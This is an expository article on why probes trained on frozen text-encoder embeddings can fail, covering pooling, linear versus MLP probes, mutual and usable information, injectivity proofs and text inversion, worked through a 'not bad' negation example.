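# Limits of probes trained on frozen representations

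## What is a probe on a frozen representation?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of an input from the vectors that a larger, already trained model computes for that input. For example, it might predict whether a sentence expresses praise or a complaint. Training on labelled examples changes only the probe, and the larger model's weights stay fixed, which is why people call its representation "frozen". Researchers began probing neural networks in the mid-2010s to find out what information their internal vectors hold. Companies now also use probes as detectors that run alongside a large language model and need little compute. In both settings, a low score is hard to interpret because a probe can fail for reasons that have little to do with the larger model.

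### From text to one vector

The larger model is the encoder, a trained network that turns an input into vectors of numbers. A text encoder cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, in which each token's vector picks up information from the tokens around it. The vector for "bad" in "not bad" can therefore differ from the vector for "bad" alone. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical encoder, a small open model from Google with 24 layers. It turns a ten-token sentence into ten vectors of 768 numbers each.

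Most applications want one vector per text, whatever the text's length. Pooling combines the token vectors into one, and the usual method is to average them. For a text of $T$ tokens with vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$, mean pooling gives

$$h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} x_j .$$

EmbeddingGemma then applies two more linear maps, one that expands this average to 3,072 numbers and one that reduces it back to 768. An encoder's final output vector for an input is called the input's embedding.

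Other ways to pool are to keep only the first or last token's vector, or to learn a weighting of the tokens (attention pooling). The choice often makes little difference, but it can matter a lot. In the comparison by Schechter Vera and colleagues, mean pooling averaged 53.6 across task types, and the alternatives averaged between 52.6 and 53.1. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), an early and influential paper on sentence embeddings, compared mean pooling with max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each coordinate. On a sentence-similarity test, the two scored within two points of each other under one training objective, but under another, mean pooling scored 87.44 and max pooling 69.92.

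Averaging also discards information. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) points out that two texts can have nearly the same average even when their token vectors are spread out quite differently. The paper introduces a measure of this collapse, from 0 to 1, and applies it to pairs drawn from 1,000 random Wikipedia texts. BERT, a standard older encoder, averaged 0.396. E5 and GTE, which start from BERT and add training to pull related texts together, averaged 0.029 and 0.018. In one other encoder, this kind of training raised the average from 0.242 to 0.313. Modern encoders therefore mostly avoid the problem on random pairs of texts, but these results provide little evidence about harder cases, such as pairs that differ by a single "not".

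Freezing the encoder means that its weights don't change during later training. The error signal used to adjust the probe is not passed back through the embedding into the encoder. This saves a lot of computation, because the encoder processes each text only once and fitting a probe to the stored vectors is a small statistics problem. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, embedded thousands of sentences with eleven encoders, one of them with four billion parameters, and fitted all the probes on a two-core processor without a graphics card.

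### Linear and MLP probes

The simplest probe is linear. It computes

$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is the embedding, $W$ holds one row of weights per class and $b$ holds one offset per class. The expression $Wh + b$ gives a score for each class, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With two classes this reduces to a single weighted sum, $w \cdot h + b$, whose sign decides the answer. On a 768-number embedding such a probe has 769 parameters. Geometrically it places a flat boundary in the embedding space and calls everything on one side positive.

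Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label. For a linear probe this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum (Alain and Bengio, 2016, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*). It can still stop too early or fit chance patterns in the training set.

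A property is linearly readable if a linear probe can predict it from the embedding on new inputs. A probe can put its weight on one useful direction and ignore the rest, so it can read a property even when that direction accounts for little of the embeddings' variance. In Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the largest encoder in Moghadasi's study, the direction from the average negative sentence to the average positive one accounted for only 4.3% of the variance, yet a linear probe recovered sentiment with 91.3% accuracy. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness between embeddings, barely reflected sentiment. It was on average only 0.029 higher for pairs of sentences with the same sentiment than for pairs with opposite sentiment.

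An MLP probe (for "multilayer perceptron") puts at least one hidden layer between the embedding and the output:

$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big).$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so each hidden unit switches on only when its weighted sum is positive. By combining such units, the probe can respond to patterns like "this coordinate is high while that one is low", which no single weighted sum can express. However, with 256 hidden units on a 768-number embedding, the probe has about 197,000 parameters, and its result depends on its random starting weights. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) saw enough variation between starting points, especially with nonlinear probes, that they trained many copies and kept the ones that did best on validation data.

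Scoring every token with a linear probe and averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the token vectors and scoring the average. An MLP probe's hidden layer makes the two results differ. The mean-pooled MLP probe of Kramár and colleagues processes each token before averaging, so it can use details that are lost when the embeddings are pooled first.

### How a probing experiment runs

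Moghadasi's sentiment experiment shows the usual steps. Each frozen encoder embeds sentences from film reviews that people had labelled positive or negative. Of these, 4,000 are used for training and 872 for testing. Moghadasi rescales each embedding coordinate to a common spread and fits a logistic regression, the two-class linear probe, with a penalty on large weights. The probe's accuracy is the share of test sentences it labels correctly. Accuracy ranged from 77.4% for MiniLM, a small encoder from 2021, to 91.3% for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. With 872 test sentences, chance alone can move a score near 90% by about two points in either direction, so small gaps between encoders mean little.

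Training sets are often much smaller. The standard procedure in *MMTEB* (2025), a large benchmark for text embeddings, samples 8 to 16 examples per label and fits a logistic regression to them. A probe trained on so few examples must be tested on unseen items, because a flat boundary can nearly always separate 32 points (16 examples for each of two labels) in a space of 768 dimensions, however they are labeled. A linear probe could therefore fit its training set perfectly even if the labels came from coin flips. Control tasks build on this by giving a probe random labels.

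An experimenter who also has to choose something, such as which of the encoder's layers to probe, needs a third set of items. If the same items are used both to pick the best of thirty layers and to report its score, that layer will look good partly by luck. *Legible Failures* (2026), a study of how language models keep track of which item goes with which, therefore split its 600 trials into three sets of 200, one to train the probe, one to choose the layer, and one to calculate the reported numbers.

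Even a clean split shows only how the probe does on inputs like its training data. Kramár and colleagues used no prompt in more than one of their training, validation and test sets, and they deliberately drew the test sets from different kinds of text. Probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones.

### Two uses, and two meanings of a low score

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) dates the earliest work of this kind to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. A year later, Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for image networks and called their classifiers "probes". They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network to take readings without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, a linear probe's error in naming the object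 in a picture fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers.

The two main uses of probes are to learn what a model represents and to classify inputs cheaply. Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect prompts that ask Google's Gemini model for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model read every prompt might double the cost of running the service. Gemini already computes internal vectors when it answers, so running a probe on them adds almost nothing to the cost. Their best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and sending the most uncertain 8% of cases to Flash lowered the error further. Google has since deployed similar probes.

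If a probe scores badly, an engineer who wanted a classifier knows that this probe isn't good enough on this data. The engineer can collect more examples, try an MLP probe, pay for a language model, or fine-tune the encoder by changing its weights.

A researcher who wants to know what the encoder represents learns much less from low accuracy. Belinkov quotes papers from 2017 and 2018 that took it as a sign that the representation lacks the property, although one added that the property might be present but not in a useful form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues, now lists inferring absence from low accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for benchmark questions that leaked into a model's training data, calls a negative result "weak evidence of absence".

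### A small example: "not bad"

The phrases "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" are enough to show most of what can go wrong. Each has a word valence $v$, which is +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and a negation sign $n$, which is −1 if the phrase contains "not" and +1 otherwise. The phrase's polarity is the product $v \times n$, which is +1 if the phrase is favourable overall and −1 if it is unfavourable.

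| Phrase | Word valence $v$ | Negation sign $n$ | Polarity $v \times n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| bad | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| not good | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| not bad | −1 | −1 | +1 |

An experimenter could train a probe for any of the three columns. If an embedding stored $v$ in one coordinate and $n$ in another, a linear probe could recover either of them but not polarity, because polarity is their product and no weighted sum of the two can reproduce it.

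Negation in real language has a weaker effect than multiplication by −1. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, collected human judgements of words and phrases on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding a negator lowered the score of a positive word by 0.926 on average and raised that of a negative word by 0.791. The size of the shift varied with the negator and the word, and simply reversing the score fitted the data badly. Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024), in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, asked 78 people to rate phrases by moving a mouse along a scale, for instance from "bad" to "good". For negated phrases, the cursor first moved towards the adjective's own end of the scale and then turned towards the other end, but it stopped closer to the middle than it did for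 the opposite adjective. "Not bad" is thus favourable, but less so than "good". The product $v \times n$ has the correct sign but not the correct size, which is acceptable for a probe that only has to choose between two classes.

### Why a score can mislead

Say that a linear probe for polarity scores close to 50% on phrases like these, no better than guessing. There are several possible causes:

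- The information is missing, because the encoder never computed it or because pooling averaged it away.
- The embedding contains the information, but in a form that is not linearly readable.
- The probe had too little data or poor training settings, or it read the wrong place, such as an unsuitable layer or token.
- The labels are noisy, so that even a perfect reading of the property would disagree with some of them.

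A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on exactly which property the experimenter chooses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes that tried to tell black stones from white ones in the model's internal vectors were right only 62–75% of the time, but accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead predicted whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A stone's colour depends on both whose stone it is and which colour is about to move, much as polarity depends on $v$ and $n$. From the first result alone, an experimenter might have concluded that the model kept poor track of the board.

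High scores also need careful interpretation, because a probe may be detecting a confound, another property that correlates with the labels. Barez and colleagues point out that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for nouns and verbs may partly detect whether words are common or rare. For polarity, the obvious confound is word valence. If nine in ten phrases contain no "not", a probe that reads only $v$ will score 90% on polarity but get every negated phrase wrong.

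## Does a failed probe mean the information is missing?

In the standard mathematical sense of information, a language model's internal vectors almost always contain the information in the text, so a failed probe probably doesn't mean the property is missing. But this sense ignores how hard the information is to extract, and by that measure an untrained network does as well as a trained one. A newer measure, usable information, counts only what a specified kind of predictor could extract from the vector, which better fits the question behind most probing experiments.

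### What a probe's score bounds

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Let $T$ be the property to predict, such as polarity (it no longer stands for a number of tokens), and let $R$ be the embedding. The entropy

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 p(t)$$

is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the embedding. If half of all phrases are favourable and half are not, the entropy of polarity is one bit. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the embedding is known, and the mutual information is the difference:

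$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

It equals $H(T)$ if the embedding settles the property completely, and zero if the embedding is no help at all.

Nobody can calculate $H(T \mid R)$ directly for real embeddings, because it depends on the true probabilities $p(t \mid r)$. A probe supplies its own probabilities $q(t \mid r)$ instead. Its average penalty, the cross-entropy from the previous section measured in bits, splits into two parts:

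$$H_q(T \mid R) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(t \mid r)\big] = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(t \mid r)}{q(t \mid r)}\right].$$

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. It is the price of using the wrong probabilities, and it is never negative. The probe's cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as the true conditional entropy, which gives

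$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applied this bound to part-of-speech labels in eleven languages. For English, the labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT's vectors reached a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The vectors therefore hold at least 3.38 bits about part of speech, subject to sampling error. A worse probe would have given a lower figure for the same vectors. A probe that only guesses gives a bound of zero, which holds for every embedding.

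As with accuracy, only the cross-entropy on held-out data counts.

### The embedding holds what the sentence holds

The data-processing inequality is the rule that computation cannot add mutual information. For any function $f$,

$$I(T; f(R)) \;\le\; I(T;R),$$

because anyone who has $R$ can compute $f(R)$ and make the same predictions from it. An encoder is a function of the sentence $S$, so an embedding cannot hold more information about a property than the sentence does. If no two sentences share an embedding, there is also a function that leads back from the embedding to the sentence. The inequality then applies in the other direction too, and the two quantities must be equal:

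$$I(T;R) = I(T;S).$$

Pimentel and colleagues derived this equality for the full sequence of vectors that BERT gives for a sentence, and it holds for every property. They argued that looking for syntax in contextual embeddings is in this sense "nonsensical", because the answer is known in advance.

If a property can't be determined from the text, it can't be determined from the text's embedding either. A friend who texts "not bad" may mean it sincerely or sarcastically, and no encoder can recover the intended tone from those words alone.

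The bound can be loose even with a strong probe. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each case and kept the one that did best on validation data. For Turkish, the chosen probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech with BERT's vectors and 0.23 with fastText's, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. If BERT's vectors identify the word, they hold at least as much information about part of speech as fastText's, so the higher uncertainty means the probe failed to extract some of it.

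All this assumes that every embedding is unique. Pimentel and colleagues argued that an exact match would be extremely unlikely, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. That argument would hold if the vectors were random, but an encoder's parts can merge different inputs. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales a vector to a standard spread, so two vectors that differ only in scale come out practically the same.

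### A proof that different texts get different vectors

Five years later, in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability one, decoder-only language models (the design behind GPT) are injective, meaning that any two different texts give different hidden states for the last token. Only the last token's hidden state, or vector, can reflect the whole text, because each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it.

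The argument fixes two texts, $s$ and $s'$, and treats the squared distance between their last states as a function of the model's weights $\theta$:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2 .$$

The model's components are all real-analytic, meaning that near any point a power series reproduces them exactly, so $h$ is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. One set of weights that gives the two texts different states rules out the first case. If the difference begins before the last position, Nikolaou and colleagues find such weights by setting one attention head so that the last position draws almost entirely on the token where the texts first differ. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two texts the same state. The vocabulary and maximum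 length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs of texts, and the probability that any pair shares a state is also zero.

Training by gradient descent keeps the probability of a collision at zero after any finite number of steps. Each step is also a real-analytic map, from old weights to new ones, and it doesn't collapse a set of weights with positive volume into one with zero volume.

The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and step sizes between 0 and 1, which are fairly mild conditions. Someone could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two vocabulary items the same input vector. The theorem does not cover BERT, whose tokens draw on context from both sides, or the average of a text's token vectors.

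More basically, the proof treats weights as real numbers, but computers round them. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extended the theory to every layer but pointed out that stored weights lie on a finite grid. Every set of grid points has zero volume, so the argument doesn't rule out any weights that a computer can store.

Experiments therefore have to test whether collisions occur in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code, and compared the last-token states in about five billion pairs. They found no collisions, defined as states within 0.000001 of each other, in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they then took the ten texts whose states were closest together, added every possible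 next token to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof from hidden states to the model's output probabilities, with the same reservation about rounding.

### Recovering the text

If each text has a unique representation, an inverse exists, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. According to *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026), such an inverse exists for all language models on a finite collection of texts, but invertibility in the second sense requires an inversion function that works in practice.

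Nikolaou and colleagues found a way to recover the input text from the hidden states of decoder-only models. Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses the states of all tokens at one layer and works from left to right. The first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces that state. It then keeps this token and searches for the second in the same way. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 texts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, in 28 seconds per text on average. Trying the vocabulary in random order also worked but took over an hour per text.

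Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a different search on GPT-2's last layer. Their method adjusts a continuous vector until the model's output matches the observed state, then chooses a nearby real token. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts exactly, and 97.5% with twice as many optimisation steps and five times as many candidate tokens. Most errors involved common function words, whose input vectors lie close to many others. The errors seem to come from a weakness in the search, since SIPIT recovered all 100 texts in a direct comparison.

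Unlike a probe, these methods can run the model to check each guess. Exact recovery is therefore strong evidence that the representation contains the information, but weak evidence that a probe of ordinary size could extract it.

Pooled embeddings are a harder case, since one vector must represent the whole text. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model, Vec2Text, to guess a text from its embedding. The model repeatedly embeds its guess, compares the result with the target embedding, and corrects the guess. For 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open encoder, it recovered none exactly on the first guess, but 92% after 50 rounds of correction with several candidate texts kept at each round. The embeddings were the same in both cases, so judging them by the first guess alone would have badly underestimated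 the information they contained.

Longer texts are much harder to recover. With embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the same method recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens exactly, but 8% of texts of about 81 tokens. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied Vec2Text to newer commercial encoders, using short texts of 60 to 80 characters and at most five rounds of correction. It recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. For GTR-base the figures were 14.8% and 11.1%, far below the earlier 92%. Because the two studies differed in how much they searched as well as in their texts, these rates are best read as minimums.

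Partly recovering a text from its embedding does not require a decoder trained for that particular encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) reports a general method whose token F1, a measure of word overlap, stayed near 50 out of 100 for texts of 16 to 128 tokens. Word overlap is a weak test for polarity, though, because a reconstruction can get nearly every word right and still drop the one "not" that reverses the meaning. The results on short texts are good evidence that an embedding of "not bad" holds both words, but it is still unclear whether the pooled embedding of a long paragraph preserves a single negation.

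### What rounding and pooling change

Because of rounding, some long texts must share an embedding. An embedding of 768 numbers, stored with 16 bits each, can take at most $2^{12{,}288}$ values, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $2^{14{,}966}$ texts of 1,000 tokens. Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, though, and an embedding of this size has more than enough possible values to distinguish ordinary sentences.

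Coarser rounding can also make the hidden states of real texts identical. If rounding has a step of $\delta$, two $d$-dimensional vectors can only become identical if they were at most $\delta\sqrt{d}$ apart. Von Strauss used this bound to work out when rounding is safe. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096-dimensional states, so a step smaller than 1/64 of the distance between the two closest states guarantees that none will merge. In tests on 100,000 texts, rounding each coordinate to 8 bits caused no collisions. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of texts collided, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 4-bit numbers, but they rounded the model's weights, not its hidden states.

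The states for some texts come very close together even without such drastic rounding. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that if the effect of position fades with distance, repeating the last token of a long enough text changes the final state by an arbitrarily small amount. In Gemma 7B, the states for two strings of ones that differed by a single extra "1" were almost indistinguishable at machine precision after about 50 digits. The states converged more slowly when the digits varied, and adding a comma every third digit kept them apart in a copying task. These results are compatible with the injectivity theorem, which guarantees only that the distance between states is above zero. When that distance falls below machine precision, the information is lost and no probe can recover it.

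Pooling can cause the same trouble. If one token's vector changes and the others stay the same, averaging over 500 tokens divides the difference by 500. A probe may then need very large weights to detect the difference, which makes the probe sensitive to noise. Morris and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to pooled embeddings cut their reconstruction score to 13% of its original value, while search quality fell by only 2%.

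Information can be missing when a text is long and repetitive, when the state is coarsely rounded, or when pooling has averaged a detail away. It is seldom missing from a language model's hidden states on ordinary text. The words of a text determine its polarity, so hidden states that preserve the words contain that information even if the encoder never computed the polarity. "The encoder never computed it", one of the possible causes listed in the previous section, is therefore not a reason for mutual information to be low.

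That also makes mutual information useless for ranking representations. The injectivity theorem holds for random starting weights, so an untrained decoder-only model has the same mutual information with polarity as a trained one. It is also the same for the first layer, the last layer and the raw text. Yet people train encoders because their embeddings are easier to work with than raw text. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this and called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", but did not attempt one.

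### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an army that intercepts its opponent's encrypted orders. The orders have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to an analyst who can't break the code.

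The remedy is to name the predictors that the analyst may use. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable uncertainty about $T$ given $R$ is the lowest average penalty that any member of the family can achieve, or approach:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[r](t)\big].$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid \varnothing)$ is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input and must give every case the same probabilities. Usable information is the reduction that the embedding brings:

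$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R).$$

Xu and colleagues require that predictors in the family $\mathcal V$ be able to ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, the definition reduces to mutual information.

For probes the two measures fit together neatly. A softmax probe with an offset for each class can match the overall label frequencies, so $H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid \varnothing)$ is simply $H(T)$. For any probe $q$ in the family it follows that

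$$H(T) - H_q(T \mid R) \;\le\; I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T) \;\le\; I(T;R).$$

The gap on the left comes from poor training or too little data. The gap on the right is information in the embedding that no probe of this kind can use.

Processing data can increase its usable information, even though, by the data-processing inequality, it can't increase mutual information. Suppose $t$ decrypts an encrypted message. An analyst who can use any function gains nothing from having the message decrypted first, because they could already apply $t$ themselves and then predict. A restricted analyst may be allowed to use a predictor $f$ but not the combination $f(t(\cdot))$, in which case decrypting the message for them makes the prediction possible. An encoder does something similar when it turns words into an embedding from which a weighted sum can recover sentiment.

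Researchers can also estimate usable information from data. For families of limited complexity, Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the sampling error, which typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ examples. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, T5-base, on sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one copy with the sentences and one without, then compared the two copies' penalties on held-out pairs. The sentences provided 0.969 usable bits. The words the two sentences shared provided 0.289 on their own, so a model could do part of the task without comparing the sentences' meanings.

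A probing result always depends on the chosen family of probes. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that two representations can appear different when tested with a restricted family of predictors but equivalent when tested with a more powerful one. A statement that an embedding "lacks" polarity is therefore incomplete without the kind of probe used.

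### "Not bad" in bits

Suppose that the four phrases from the previous section, "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad", are equally common, and that the embedding $R$ consists of word valence $v$ and negation sign $n$. Polarity is $T = v \times n$. Two phrases are favourable and two are not, so $H(T)$ is one bit. The pair $(v, n)$ determines polarity, so $H(T \mid R)$ is zero and the mutual information between $R$ and $T$ is one bit, the maximum.

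A linear probe computes a score $av + bn + c$, where a positive score means "favourable". Its penalty on each phrase is $\log_2(1 + e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the score multiplied by the true polarity:

| Phrase | Polarity | Margin $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| good | +1 | $a + b + c$ |
| bad | −1 | $a - b - c$ |
| not good | −1 | $-a + b - c$ |
| not bad | +1 | $-a - b + c$ |

The four margins add up to zero for any choice of weights, so raising the margin on one phrase lowers the total margin on the others by the same amount. The penalty curve is convex, so the average penalty is at least the penalty at the average margin of zero, which is $\log_2(1 + e^0)$, or one bit. Setting all the weights to zero achieves this minimum. Even the best linear probe therefore removes none of the one bit of uncertainty, and the usable information is zero.

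If the encoder adds a third coordinate that holds the product $v \times n$, mutual information stays at one bit, because the new coordinate is a function of the other two. But a linear probe can now put a weight $w$ on that coordinate and get a penalty of $\log_2(1 + e^{-w})$ on every phrase. This is about 0.01 bits at $w = 5$ and approaches zero as $w$ grows, so the usable information for linear probes rises from zero to one bit. An MLP probe could have extracted that bit without the third coordinate.

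The usable information also depends on how often each kind of phrase occurs. Suppose that nine in ten phrases contain no "not", as in the previous section, and that "good" and "bad" are still equally common. The best linear probe then uses only $v$ and assigns its answer a probability of 0.9, which matches its accuracy. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the usable information is 0.53 bits, although the embedding is unchanged.

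| Embedding and data | Mutual information | Usable by linear probes | Usable by MLP probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ and $n$, balanced phrases | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| $v$, $n$ and $v \times n$, balanced phrases | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| $v$ and $n$, nine in ten phrases without "not" | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |

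## Why can a linear probe miss a property the embedding contains?

A linear probe computes a single weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, so it can miss a property for two reasons. The property may depend on how several stored features combine, as polarity depends on valence and negation, in which case no choice of weights will work. Four phrases are enough to prove that this can happen. Alternatively, the encoder may give the property its own direction but store so many other features in the same space that they interfere with the probe's output. It is less clear how much this interference matters in real encoders, because the known bounds mostly concern all features or all subsets at once, while a probing experiment usually concerns only one.

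### No weighted sum gives polarity

Suppose again that the embedding consists of word valence $v$ and negation sign $n$, so that a linear probe's score is $av + bn + c$. To get all four phrases right, its weights must satisfy

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{good:} \quad & a + b + c > 0 \\
\text{not bad:} \quad & -a - b + c > 0 \\
\text{bad:} \quad & -a + b + c < 0 \\
\text{not good:} \quad & a - b + c < 0
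\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the conditions for the two favourable phrases gives $2c > 0$, while adding those for the two unfavourable phrases gives $2c < 0$. These contradict each other, so no linear probe can recover polarity from $v$ and $n$.

More dimensions don't help by themselves. Suppose a 768-number embedding has the form $h = h_0 + v\,p + n\,q$, where $h_0$, $p$ and $q$ are fixed vectors. Any weighted sum of its coordinates is still a multiple of $v$ plus a multiple of $n$ plus a constant, so the same proof applies.

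A linear probe can classify at most three of the four phrases correctly. The score $v + n - 1$, for example, is positive only for "good", so it misclassifies only "not bad". Logistic regression, however, doesn't find this rule on balanced data. The rule has a loss of 0.45 bits on each of the three phrases it gets right but 4.40 bits on "not bad", an average of 1.44. Setting all the weights to zero gives a loss of one bit per phrase, which the previous section showed to be the minimum. The loss is strictly convex in $a$, $b$ and $c$, so no other weights reach that minimum. Training therefore ends at $a = b = c = 0$, and the probe gives every phrase a probability of one half.

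Real samples are rarely perfectly balanced, and a small imbalance can change the probe's accuracy a lot. If "good" is slightly more common than the other three phrases in the training data, the fitted $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all small, positive and nearly equal. The score is then positive for every phrase except "not bad". The probe therefore classifies only "good" correctly, and its accuracy on a balanced test set is 25%. If instead "not bad" is slightly rarer than the others, the fit is a scaled-down version of $v + n - 1$ and the accuracy is 75%. So an accuracy well below 50% doesn't always mean the experiment has a bug.

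Adding the product $v \times n$ as a third coordinate solves the problem, as the previous section showed. An MLP probe can build the product itself from two hidden units, because for values of ±1

$$v \times n = \mathrm{ReLU}(v + n) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-v - n) - 1 .$$

*Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) treats curved boundaries as flat ones in a larger space whose extra coordinates are products of the original ones. A 768-dimensional embedding has 294,528 products of two different coordinates, which is one reason to let an MLP probe learn the few that are useful.

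The encoder may also have done the work already. For any pair of opposites, consider the vector

$$D = h(\text{good}) - h(\text{bad}) - h(\text{not good}) + h(\text{not bad}).$$

$D$ is zero if the embedding contains only $v$ and $n$. A linear probe with weights $w$ that classifies all four phrases correctly must have $w \cdot D > 0$, because $w \cdot D$ is the sum of the probe's margins on those phrases. For the probe to work on "happy" and "sad" as well, the same $w$ must also have a positive inner product with the $D$ for that pair. A linear probe can therefore read polarity across many adjectives only if negation shifts their embeddings in a reasonably consistent way beyond adding a fixed "not" vector.

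### A 90% score without negation

Now let a share $r$ of the phrases contain "not", with positive and negative words equally common among both the negated and the plain phrases. Logistic regression on $v$ and $n$ then ends at

$$a = \ln\frac{1 - r}{r}, \qquad b = c = 0 .$$

At $r = 0.5$ this gives zero weights, as before. At $r = 0.1$ it gives $a = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$, which is the probe from the earlier sections that reads only valence and scores 90%.

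The probe's weight on $n$ is exactly zero, even though $n$ is one of the embedding's two coordinates. Someone who checked the weights to see whether the encoder marks negation would wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

A linear probe could score even higher here. The rule $v + n - 1$ is wrong only about "not bad", which makes up 5% of the phrases, so it scores 95%. Logistic regression doesn't choose this rule because it minimises the penalty, not the number of errors. An experimenter who reported only overall accuracy might conclude that either probe detects polarity well, but on the negated phrases alone the logistic regression probe scores 0% and the rule scores 50%. Real text contains many more shortcuts of this kind, but reporting accuracy separately for each of the four combinations is enough to reveal this one.

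### How many labellings can a flat boundary produce?

There are 16 ways to label four points as positive or negative. If the points lie in a plane and no three are on a line, a straight boundary can produce 14 of these labelings. When the phrases are at the corners of a square, the two labelings it can't produce are polarity and its reverse.

The general count, usually named after Cover although older versions go back to the mathematician Schläfli, concerns $N$ points in $d$ dimensions. For a probe with an offset, the number of labellings it can produce is

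$$L(N, d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{i}.$$

The points must be in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on one line and in three dimensions that no four lie in one plane. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation that adds one point at a time. Every labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some boundary that produces it can pass through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, which leaves the same counting problem in one dimension fewer. Hence

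$$L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d-1).$$

A linear probe can produce all 8 labellings of three points in a plane and 6 labellings of three points on a line, so it can produce 8 + 6 = 14 labellings of four points in a plane.

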